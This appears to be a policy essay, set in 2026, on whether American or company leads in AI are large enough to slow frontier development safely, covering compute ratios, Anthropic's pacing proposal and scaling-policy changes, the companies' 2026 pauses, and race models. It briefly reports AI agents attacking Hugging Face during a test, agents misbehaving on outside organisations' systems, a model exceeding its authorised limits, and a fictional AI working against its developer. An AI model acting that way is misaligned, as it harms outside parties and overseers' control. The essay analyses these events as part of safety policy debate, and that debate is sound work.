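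The other policy would let companies keep building at full speed but make them wait longer before releasing each new model. ChinaTalk expects this to preserve the true gap and perhaps widen it, since Chinese developers would have to wait longer for new models to learn from. Suppose an American company finishes a model on 1 January and releases it on 1 March, and a Chinese company matches it on 1 October. The American company then starts waiting six months longer before release.

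| | Chinese match arrives | Months after American release | Months after American completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra delay | 1 October | 7 | 9 |
| Six-month delay, China relies entirely on released models | 1 April | 7 | 15 |
| Six-month delay, China relies on them for half its progress | 1 January | 4 | 12 |
| Six-month delay, China doesn't rely on them | 1 October | 1 | 9 |

The true gap never shrinks in this example, but the gap measured by release date falls to one month in the last row. Officials who watched only public releases would think China had almost caught up and might abandon the policy for no good reason.

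mtslive, in *America First*, also expects that pacing American models would slow open models elsewhere. But a delay before release has two drawbacks as a safety measure. A company that holds its best model for six more months has to protect the weights from thieves for that long. It also continues to build and test more capable systems. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a longer wait before release would not have prevented the attack.

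### Spending the compute advantage on safety

Parrack thinks the United States can pace AI development without losing its lead over China, by running frontier research below full speed while continuing to deploy AI. In his view, the country's real advantage is a lead in compute worth several years, rather than its lead of a few months in research.

More compute lets a company run more experiments and more AI researchers at once, but research does not speed up in proportion, because some steps have to wait for others. Parrack estimates that a leading American company with 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart would do research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. The speedup is roughly the square root of the compute advantage.

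Because of that relation, giving up the last part of the compute advantage slows research the least. The American company could match its counterpart's research speed with 1 ÷ 3.5, or 29%, of its compute. If it used twice its counterpart's compute, or 57% of its own, it would advance about 1.4 times as fast and still have 43% left for safety and security.

Parrack also argues that pacing might not slow the United States down. Accidents, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months in 2026, and the company notified more than 100 organisations that its agents might have misbehaved on their systems. A steadier pace might have prevented some of this. It would also give companies time to improve their security. Without better security, China could steal much of the American lead. These benefits are plausible, but they depend on companies using the time well, because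 a company that only trained its models more slowly would have the same accidents later.

He examines three objections. The first is that China might combine its companies' compute in one project while American companies continued to work separately. His figures suggest that this would not be enough for China to win. He calculates that if China put half its AI compute into research, each leading American company could match that amount with a small fraction of its own, and the United States would then have about 17 times as much compute as China left for everything else.

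That last figure assumes only one American effort to match China's research. If China has one unit of compute and the United States has nine, and each uses half a unit for research, the United States has 8.5 units left and China has 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. If five American companies each matched China's research, they would use 2.5 units in total. The United States would then have 6.5 units left to China's 0.5, which is still a large advantage at 13 to 1.

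Pooling would matter more if China put everything into one project. Five equal American companies would have 1.8 units each against China's one, and under the square-root relation, each would do research only 1.3 times as fast as the Chinese project. The American companies could respond by working together, but Amodei notes that some forms of coordination raise legal problems and would need the government's help.

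The second, more serious objection is that export controls might fail while the United States was slowing down, since the argument depends on compute. Astral Codex Ten describes projections by the Institute for Progress in which, without smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026. With smuggling at its usual rate, the ratio would fall to about 10 to 1, and large sales of advanced chips to China could reduce it to about 2 to 1.

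If the two countries' total compute eventually reached these ratios, the Institute's rate would imply US leads of 16, 11 and 3 months respectively. A slowdown that would leave the United States ahead with strict controls could therefore let China catch up without them.

The third objection is that the United States might accidentally slow down too much and let China pull ahead. Whether the United States could recover depends on how much faster than China it could advance. If it fell three months behind and went back to advancing 1.9 times as fast as China, it would catch up in 3 ÷ 0.9, or about 3.3 months. At 1.3 times China's speed, catching up would take ten months.

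But the figure of 1.9 applies only when both sides have equally good models. If China had pulled ahead, it would also have better AI models doing its research. If these made its research 1.5 times as fast, the United States would need 7.5 months (3 ÷ 0.4) to catch up. If they made it 1.9 times as fast, the United States would not catch up.

Parrack's second line of defence is that the United States could deploy about nine times as much AI as China even if their models were equally good, so it could use several AI systems to defend against each Chinese attacker. This would help if the models were equal, but many weaker systems may not be able to stop a much more capable one. An accidental loss of the lead is therefore recoverable only if the United States notices quickly. To do that, it would need to know how good China's unreleased models were, which public measures don't show.

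### Amodei's proposal

Amodei says AI began to advance much faster around the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help build their successors, a process called *recursive self-improvement*. Under his plan, companies would keep training new models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would check that they had.

He proposes three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which Anthropic has already promised to do. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on how fast they advance. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify the other side's compliance.

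Amodei treats the lead over China as the limit on how much democracies can slow down by themselves. If they slow by more, he writes, Chinese projects will pull ahead. He therefore wants to keep the lead as large as possible. If he means the measured gap of about seven months, and the Institute for Progress is right that China would need about 13 months to overtake, his limit is stricter than it needs to be.

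In November 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* set out principles for new laws and described Anthropic's voluntary measures. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that he wants a legally required waiting period of 60 to 90 days to prevent a new model from building its successor without human involvement. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day trial period and delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

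Six weeks is about a fifth of a seven-month lead, and 90 days is more than two fifths. The waiting period would probably slow progress by less than its full length, since people and older models could continue research in the meantime. But it would apply to each new model, so the lost time would add up if Chinese companies faced no similar rule.

Some people who worry about AI safety think this is still too little. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, argues that Anthropic is itself racing towards superintelligence and encouraging others to do the same, while its safety standards remain far too low.

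### Would any lead feel large enough?

The Trump administration has treated the same lead as a reason to keep going. The White House titled its AI plan *Winning the Race*. David Sacks, who was Trump's chief AI adviser, said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts".

Sacks also pushed to loosen restrictions on selling American chips abroad, as 80,000 Hours points out. These positions are hard to reconcile. At the Institute's rate, losing one month of lead equals giving up about 19% of American compute. The fall in the compute ratio from 10:1 to 2:1 in Astral Codex Ten's example would eventually remove more than seven months of lead.

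Modest safety rules would shorten the US lead very little. Astral Codex Ten estimated in 2025 that laws requiring companies to publish safety policies and test for dangerous abilities would add 1 to 2% to the cost of training. That would reduce a tenfold compute advantage to about 9.8-fold and cut the lead by roughly three days. This is a good argument for those laws but not for the slowdown that Amodei proposes, which would shorten the lead much more.

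Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, doubts that a larger lead would persuade many people that the United States could slow down. She asked people in Washington how large the lead would have to be, and nobody gave her a clear answer. She thinks that fear of losing makes people focus on China's other strengths, even when these contribute little to its best models. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but its developers don't have enough chips to use it. People also worry about Chinese researchers going home, though 87 of 100 who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at one in 2025.

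Her argument exposes a problem with building up a lead first and using it to slow down later. One way to widen the lead is to let AI systems improve themselves faster, which is the danger that pacing is meant to reduce. A government could avoid postponing the slowdown forever by deciding in advance how much of its lead to give up. It might, for instance, slow down while its best estimate of the lead stayed above four months and speed up again if the estimate fell below that. It would need to average several measures over time, because the timing of releases alone can make the gap seem to double.

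China may see the plan as an attempt to contain it. Amodei would slow American companies only as far as their lead allows, while holding Chinese companies back with tighter limits on chips and distillation. In July 2026 American officials complained about distillation at meetings in Chengdu. According to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments.

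Anthropic expects China to be most willing to cooperate on safety if the United States defends its compute advantage. Jervis's argument about security supports the opposite view, since a rival has good reason to distrust a stronger state that wants to stay stronger. China has its own reasons to control AI within its borders. In September 2026 its minister of state security warned that AI could threaten the country's political security and help attackers exploit software weaknesses. These concerns don't show that China would accept staying behind the United States permanently.

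A lead in models may also be worth less than both sides assume. Astral Codex Ten describes China's strategy as accepting models that are one or two years behind but putting them to use faster in factories, robots, drones and weapons. A weaker Chinese model that guides missiles might then matter more than a better American one that mostly answers questions. This strategy would fail if the leading models became capable enough to give their owner a decisive advantage, but Astral Codex Ten thinks most Chinese leaders don't expect that.

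If they are right, the United States could slow its training considerably without losing much, as long as it kept using AI. Parrack's version of pacing allows this because it limits research rather than deployment. Rules that discourage ordinary organisations from using AI would hurt most in such a contest. Astral Codex Ten's example is a 2024 Colorado law that requires schools, hospitals and businesses to do yearly assessments if they use AI to make decisions about people.

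## Does a single leading AI company have the same room for error?

American companies have produced every leading model on Epoch AI's capabilities index since 2023, but none has stayed in first place for long. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that, as of June 2026, first place had since changed hands 17 times and the median model had held it for about seven weeks. The longest of these later leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months.

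These figures count models, so a company that replaces its own best model may add to the total. Some leads were also small. When Claude Fable 5 took first place in 2026, it scored 161 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 160, according to ProPakistani. The index has been rising by about 15 points a year, so one point equals three to four weeks of progress. Epoch AI notes that scores can shift slightly as it adds data, so a lead this small could disappear without anyone releasing a new model.

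Companies also regain the lead. Anthropic retook first place with Fable 5, having last held it in 2024, and its business grew rapidly in the meantime. A company can therefore recover from being overtaken if it can afford to keep training new models. But these companies don't have a large enough lead to lose several months without being overtaken.

### What a company lacks

While the United States still had its territory, taxpayers and armed forces after it lost the Vietnam War, an AI company's most valuable products lose much of their value within months. Anthropic published a prospectus in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the previous quarter came from models less than six months old.

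Delay is expensive because developers recover much of what they spend on training in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up and profits shrink, according to Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI quoted by Willison (2026). Since January 2026, the best models with published weights have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, according to Epoch AI. A company that released nothing for that long would be competing with models of similar quality that anyone could download for free.

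Some of a company's spending continues whether or not it has customers. Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, which is nearly 13 years of revenue at its pace in the first half of 2026. Revenue growth reduces this burden. At the third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion that Mowshowitz gives in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commitment equals about six years of revenue.

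Mowshowitz also reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, so a few months' delay would not ruin it. He thinks its models were weaker than its rivals' in that quarter, yet its revenue still grew by 45% over the previous one, a sharp slowdown from 145%.

Companies with other businesses have more room for error. Meta's Llama 4 models disappointed people in 2025, but Meta could pay for a new research group from its advertising revenue, and it released a new model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. Anthropic, by contrast, earns substantially all of its revenue from AI and depends on Google and Amazon, which are its shareholders and suppliers and also resell its models.

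A state can also pass laws that bind every company within its borders. An AI company cannot inspect a competitor's unreleased work or stop the competitor from training a model, and an agreement between companies to slow down might break competition law.

Amodei describes a weaker kind of influence in his November 2026 essay. When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This could work well for inexpensive measures, but a rival has much less reason to copy a long delay, because it would lose revenue immediately and might gain only a few recruits.

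### When companies promise to wait

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for handling catastrophic risks. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company had committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

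Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this with commitments that depend on what competitors do. These commitments apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large teams of top researchers.

| Anthropic's position | What it commits to |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon | Delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
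| Strong evidence shows that all competitors at this level have contained the risk | Match or exceed their safety, delaying if necessary |
| Competitors are close, and at least one has weak safeguards | No commitment to delay |

The bottom row is the situation that the policy's commitments leave out, and the policy does not list it. It is also the situation Anthropic is most likely to face, because first place changes hands so often. The commitment in the top row does not specify how many months would make a lead significant.

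Anthropic's reason is that a careful company could make the world less safe by stopping alone. The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the careful company could no longer do safety research on the best models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

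Roger Dearnaley gave a numerical example of this argument in a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). In his example, a company thinks advanced AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if the company develops it first, but only a 60% chance if a competitor does. The chance of a good outcome is then 60% if the company stops, and 70% if it continues and has an even chance of being first.

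The benefit disappears if the company's own efforts make everyone hurry. If that lowered both chances by 10 percentage points, the overall chance would be 60% again. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, worries about this effect. He also points out that Amodei concedes in his November essay that a company can raise others' safety standards from second place, although less effectively. If so, Anthropic has less need to lead than its policy assumes.

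OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have rules that take competitors into account. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its safeguards if it confirms that a competitor has developed or released a similarly dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is less specific. It presents some measures as recommendations for the whole industry and says that the company's adoption of them may depend on what others do.

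These clauses make most sense for misuse. If criminals can already get help from one company's model, strict safeguards on another's do less to stop them. The argument is weaker for loss of control. If two companies each have an independent 10% chance of losing control of their AI, there is a 19% chance that at least one will. If one cuts its own risk to 1%, the combined chance falls to about 11%, even if the other does nothing.

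Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that Anthropic might never have to keep an earlier pledge to slow down only if every rival did the same. The commitment based on a significant lead has a similar weakness. If every company made it and they were all within a few weeks of one another, none would have to slow down.

People also disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. An insider who pushed for the change wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy, and that it had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The insider accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving people the impression that it had bound itself. A commenter on the post argued that the original promise to delay "if needed" would have been a strange way to describe a delay that depended on other companies.

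Anthropic can still pause when its policy does not require it. The company added a clarification saying so in April 2026, which it described as a clearer statement of what was already true (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) adds that the company would "strongly consider" pausing in such cases, and by November it had done so.

### What happened when companies paused

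OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or delayed important work in 2026. *Path to Astra* describes OpenAI's August pauses, and *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes Anthropic's pauses. Most of the pauses followed incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face, but Amodei says no incident prompted the delay in November.

| Company and date | What it stopped or delayed | How long |
|---|---|---|
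| Anthropic, from February | Release of its Mythos model | About four months |
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Outside cybersecurity tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments |
| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | Until it was confident in additional safeguards |
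| OpenAI, October | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved, with no new date |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, developers reward the model for succeeding at tasks.

OpenAI did not visibly lose its position as a result of the August pauses. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and four days later Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 shared first place on the Artificial Analysis index. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 moved ahead later that month, but Anthropic had also paused some of its training that summer. It is harder to judge how much OpenAI lost by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, because releasing the model might have caused more damage than withholding it. Reuters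 reported that it had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos is the clearest case of a company giving up part of its lead. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that the delay had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This is his own estimate, and it doesn't include a figure for lost revenue. Anthropic was still one of the leading developers after the delay.

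The November delay gave Anthropic time for security work. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security and was moving more than 100 others. It also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It has promised to extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

The pause was only partial. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that small-scale research continued. Anthropic also released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, although it later paused the general release of newer frontier models until it could better detect misuse.

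Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google probably would have released them even without Anthropic's delay, since developing a model takes months. If the delay helps Anthropic's rivals, the effect should appear in 2027, when Anthropic's next model arrives later than it otherwise would have.

Outsiders have little way to check the delay because they never saw the original schedule. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might just have finished pretraining other models and planned to use its computers for later stages of training. Tech Trenches is also sceptical but believes Anthropic postponed something. Anthropic's October prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there could have legal consequences. Outside evaluators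 may be able to check future delays if they get the access Anthropic has promised them.

These pauses do not clearly show what happens when one company slows down alone, because OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed in the same months, which limited how much either could gain on the other. The companies also chose when to stop and what to continue, so they may have avoided the most harmful delays. The outcome is good evidence that a large developer can survive an interruption of a few weeks, but little evidence of whether it could survive one of six months.

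### How quickly waiting would use up a lead

Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is almost as long as the median model stays in first place. He still rejects stopping altogether, because he thinks that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and that careful developers can make the risks very small. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

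Anthropic's 14-day waiting period is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require, and Anthropic can still use a new model for safety and security research during that time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day period inadequate and wants companies to stop. To illustrate, he supposes that six more generations of Claude models separate the start of full recursive self-improvement from the most dangerous capabilities. The table below uses his six generations and assumes that a company has a 90-day lead and its rivals do not wait.

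| Waiting period for each model | Total wait over six generations | Lead used up by |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 12 weeks | Seventh generation |
| 60 days | About 12 months | Second generation |
| 90 days | About 18 months | First generation |

The losses in the table are too high, because research would not stop completely during each wait. Even so, a company acting alone could keep up only the shortest of these waits for long. The longer ones would provide close to the extra year or two that Amodei wants for safety research, but they would quickly put the company behind. A law requiring all American companies to wait would remove this problem among them, but it would not bind Chinese companies.

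### Plans for leads of different lengths

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, compared what people could do with different amounts of time. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend.

| Plan | Time available | What it would buy |
|---|---|---|
| A | About ten years | A slow transition under a strong international agreement, with very large investments in safety and security |
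| B | One to three years | Safety work during a lead that the US government treats as a top national security priority |
| C | Two to nine months | Safety work by a leading company that spends much of its own lead, without major government help |
| D | Little or no delay | Work by 10 to 30 concerned employees using about 3% of the company's compute |

A single company is therefore limited to Plan C at best, and a small difference in its lead greatly changes the plan. Anthropic's six-week delay would use up about 70% of a two-month lead but only 15% of a nine-month lead.

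Greenblatt measures the lead in Plan C against companies that are less willing to spend time on safety. An equally careful competitor might not take advantage of a delay. Suppose Anthropic is one month ahead of a company that would also slow down, and four months ahead of one that would not. Anthropic could then spend up to four months on safety if the nearer company slowed down too. But it would have to correctly predict whether that company would slow down, which is the problem of trust that Kydd's model describes.

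*AI 2027* (2025), a fictional scenario by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several co-authors, follows a company in this position, called OpenBrain. OpenBrain discovers evidence that its most capable system is working against it, while a Chinese competitor is about two months behind. In one ending, an oversight committee votes to slow down. OpenBrain restricts the system, brings in outside researchers and returns to weaker models. It then builds new models whose reasoning people can read.

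OpenBrain has a two-month lead, and the American government also forces the company's domestic competitors to sell it most of their computing power. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%. Under the square-root relation that Parrack uses, 2.5 times the compute would make its research about 1.6 times as fast, which would partly offset the slowdown.

The scenario shows what its authors thought a plausible slowdown would need. OpenBrain can recover from its mistake because a state takes resources away from its rivals, which no company could do by itself. The scenario is not evidence that this would work, and its authors do not recommend that ending.

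### Could AI research turn months into a decisive lead?

All of these plans measure a lead in time, but a three-month lead might give a company far more power if AI made research much faster. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, argues that a company a few months ahead when AI can match human researchers has a good chance of quickly building systems vastly more powerful than its competitors'. Governments might then have to rely on that company's AI to protect themselves from it.

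Kokotajlo made a similar argument in 2019. He thought a 30-year technological lead had been enough for a decisive advantage since the Industrial Revolution. If AI made progress 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years might be enough. Leads of that length are fairly common, so he thought a company might well start with one and keep it for several years.

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he later withdrew the argument because he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. When everyone discovers ideas ten times as fast, a company needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay the same number of months ahead.

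Kokotajlo compares two companies to identical cars that enter a motorway one after the other. If the first car enters three seconds ahead, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. This happens if each company relies only on its own discoveries. If most discoveries are public, it is as if a strong wind pushes both cars, and the time between them shrinks.

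Suppose the leader is three months ahead, and a company's research becomes ten times as fast once it reaches a certain level of capability. In the shared case below, nine tenths of the leader's new discoveries also reach its competitor.

| | Gap in months of progress at the old pace | Time the competitor needs to match the leader's current position |
|---|---|---|
| Before the speedup | 3 | 3 months |
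| After it, all discoveries private | 30 | 3 months |
| After it, nine tenths of discoveries shared | 3.3 | 10 days |

In the private case, the leader makes ten months of progress in each of the three months before its competitor speeds up. In the shared case, the competitor benefits from most of the leader's work and reaches the same level in about ten days. The leader is slightly further ahead in capability but has almost no time left for safety.

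The actual speedup so far is much smaller. In November METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. If only the leader had this speedup, a three-month lead would grow to about six months of progress at the old pace, which is useful but probably not decisive.

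It is also unclear how much of the companies' progress is private. The frequent changes in first place suggest that rivals soon learn, or independently discover, most of what the leader knows. But Anthropic has set up restricted computing clusters and plans to move more of its research into secure environments to protect its methods. If its competitors do the same, the case in which progress is private will become more realistic.

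Kokotajlo did not rule out a decisive advantage. He thought a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a transition lasting several years would probably have enough to gain one. He also agreed with a reader that spying and leaks might not speed up as much as AI research, which would help a leader keep its discoveries secret.

Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it did not use AI to automate its own research, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic also warned investors that this automation might produce new models faster than the company could evaluate and safeguard them. A company in that position could no longer assume that it would regain a lost lead. If it gave up a three-month lead and a competitor reached a private tenfold research speedup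 three months before it did, the competitor would be 30 months' worth of progress ahead.

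## Do competitors take greater risks when the gap is small?

A company that fears falling far behind has a reason to cut back on safety work. The temptation seems strongest when its rival is close, because saving a little time could then decide who comes first. A small gap is the most dangerous in the best-known mathematical model of such a race. Other models give different results, mainly because they use different assumptions about how valuable a lead is and whether a company that is behind can overtake by being careless.

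### How a close rival limits a leader's safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

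Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much it minds losing. A team with an *e* of 0 does not care who wins, while one with an *e* of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities and that the leader is ahead of the second team by a gap of Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ. It compares two options:

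- If it overtakes, it succeeds with a probability of about *s* − Δ, so overtaking is worth *s* − Δ.
- If it holds back, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, so holding back is worth *s* × (1 − *e*).

Overtaking is better for the second team when the leader's safety, *s*, is greater than Δ ÷ *e*. The leader can therefore raise its safety to Δ ÷ *e* without giving the second team a reason to overtake. If the gap is at least *e*, the leader can be completely safe.

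When *e* = 0.5 and the gap is 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, which leaves a 20% chance of disaster. The second team would get 0.4 by overtaking and 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 by holding back, so it gains nothing by overtaking. If the gap shrinks to 0.05, the leader has to cut its safety level to 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises to 90%.

| How much each team minds losing (*e*) | Chance of disaster, gap of 0.4 | Chance of disaster, gap of 0.05 |
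|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 90% |
| 1 | 60% | 95% |

The leader wins in all six cases. Even a tiny lead is enough to come first, but it leaves everyone in great danger.

The gap in this model is the amount of safety a laggard would have to give up to overtake the leader, so converting it into months requires another assumption. Suppose dropping every precaution would save a laggard 12 months. A seven-month lead, like the one Epoch AI measures for the United States over China, is then a gap of 0.58. With *e* = 0.5, a leader with that gap could be completely safe, while a company with a seven-week lead would have a gap of 0.13 and a safety level of only 0.27. The 12 months is invented, but whatever the figure, American companies put more pressure on one another than China puts on them, unless they mind losing to China far more than losing to one another.

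Adding teams makes the race more dangerous because the top two are then usually closer in capability. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and *e* is 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

### Race or pause

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, studied two countries that each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. A country that wins after pausing avoids catastrophe for certain. One that wins after racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, a figure the paper bases on surveys of AI researchers. The outcome depends on four variables:

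- The capability gap combines computing power, research progress and economic size.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of losing control, *C*, is measured against the value of winning safely, so *C* = 2 means that catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good.
- Technological uncertainty determines how reliably the stronger country wins.

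*W* and *C* together have the same effect as *e* in the older model, with *e* equal to *W* ÷ (1 + *C*). The important differences are that in the newer model a country can only race or pause, and the weaker country always has some chance of winning.

Each country has two thresholds, one for each choice its rival might make. Let *q* be the rival's chance of winning if both countries make the same choice. At the lower of the two levels of uncertainty that Roussel and colleagues illustrate, a country does better to pause

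- if its rival pauses and *C* is above 5.2 × *W* × *q* − 1, or
- if its rival races and *C* is above 19.7 × *W* × *q* − 1.

The leader faces a weak rival, so *q* is small and the leader's thresholds are low. The leader would probably win anyway, so racing adds little to its chances and creates a 15% risk. The laggard's thresholds are higher because it has much more to gain from extra speed.

These thresholds produce four possible outcomes, which the paper calls Preemption, Trust, Subversion and Safe Harmony. The table gives the values of *C* that lead to each when the winner takes everything.

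| Gap | Preemption: both race | Trust: both may race or both may pause | Subversion: leader pauses, laggard races | Safe Harmony: both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |
| 0.3 | never | never | below 3.9 | above 3.9 |

Roussel and colleagues' formulas imply that a small lead can be worse than none, which differs slightly from their description of mutual racing as dominant near parity. If *C* is 2, two equal countries could both pause if they trusted each other, but with a gap of 0.1, both race. The gap gives the laggard more to gain from racing, and the leader isn't far enough ahead to pause while the laggard races.

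Pausing is easier when the winner's advantage, *W*, is smaller or uncertainty is greater. With a gap of 0.2, the laggard stops racing when *C* reaches 3.6 if *W* is 1, or 2.2 if *W* is 0.7. If uncertainty doubles, two equal countries will both pause once *C* is above 2.2, instead of 8.9.

The paper argues that governments increasingly see loss of control as a serious danger, and cites petitions, opinion polls and new AI safety institutes. These are good evidence of growing concern, but they don't show whether any government thinks catastrophe is two or four times as bad as winning is good. The paper is a preprint, and two of its authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

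### A leader that pauses alone

Subversion matters most for a country that hopes its lead will let it slow down safely. Suppose the gap is 0.2, *W* is 1 and *C* is 2.

| Leader | Laggard | Leader's chance of winning | Chance of catastrophe | Leader's payoff | Laggard's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 88% | 0% | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Pauses | Races | 62% | 6% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Races | Pauses | 97% | 15% | 0.53 | −0.26 |
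| Races | Races | 88% | 15% | 0.45 | −0.20 |

The laggard does better by racing whatever the leader does. The leader knows this but still prefers to pause, because its payoff is 0.51 if it pauses and 0.45 if it races. Pausing cuts the chance of catastrophe from 15% to 6%, but the leader can't remove the remaining risk, and the laggard then has a 38% chance of winning.

A larger lead reduces this danger without making the laggard more careful. With a gap of 0.6, the chance of catastrophe falls to about 0.2%, because the laggard almost never wins. But if *C* is below about 4.2, no lead is large enough to make the laggard stop racing. Being further behind lowers both its chance of winning and its chance of causing a catastrophe, so racing remains worthwhile.

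Even that low figure depends on the race ending as soon as one country succeeds. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the loser might still build its own superintelligence. If it did so just as carelessly, the leader's victory would only have delayed the 15% risk, unless the leader could use its new AI to prevent the catastrophe.

The leader could instead try to make losing less painful. In this example, the laggard would pause if it could count on losing being worth slightly more than a third as much as winning. The leader would have to make that promise before it became overwhelmingly strong and keep it afterwards, which is the commitment problem Fearon described.

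### Does a longer lead make it easier to slow down?

In both of these models, a large enough lead makes the leader more careful. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes a race in which such a lead can make the leader less careful.

Two firms continually choose how fast to develop AI, from 0 to a maximum speed of 1. Safety knowledge advances at its own fixed speed. A disaster would end both firms' profits, and it can happen only while the more advanced firm's AI is beyond what safety knowledge can handle. Until a disaster happens, each firm earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does.

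In one example, safety advances at half the maximum speed. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, their profits grow faster by 0.5 per unit of time, so they will race if the risk of disaster is below 0.5 per unit of time. If only one firm slows down, its profits grow more slowly by 1, so it will not slow down for long unless the risk is above 1. When the risk is between 0.5 and 1, both racing and keeping pace with safety can be stable, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

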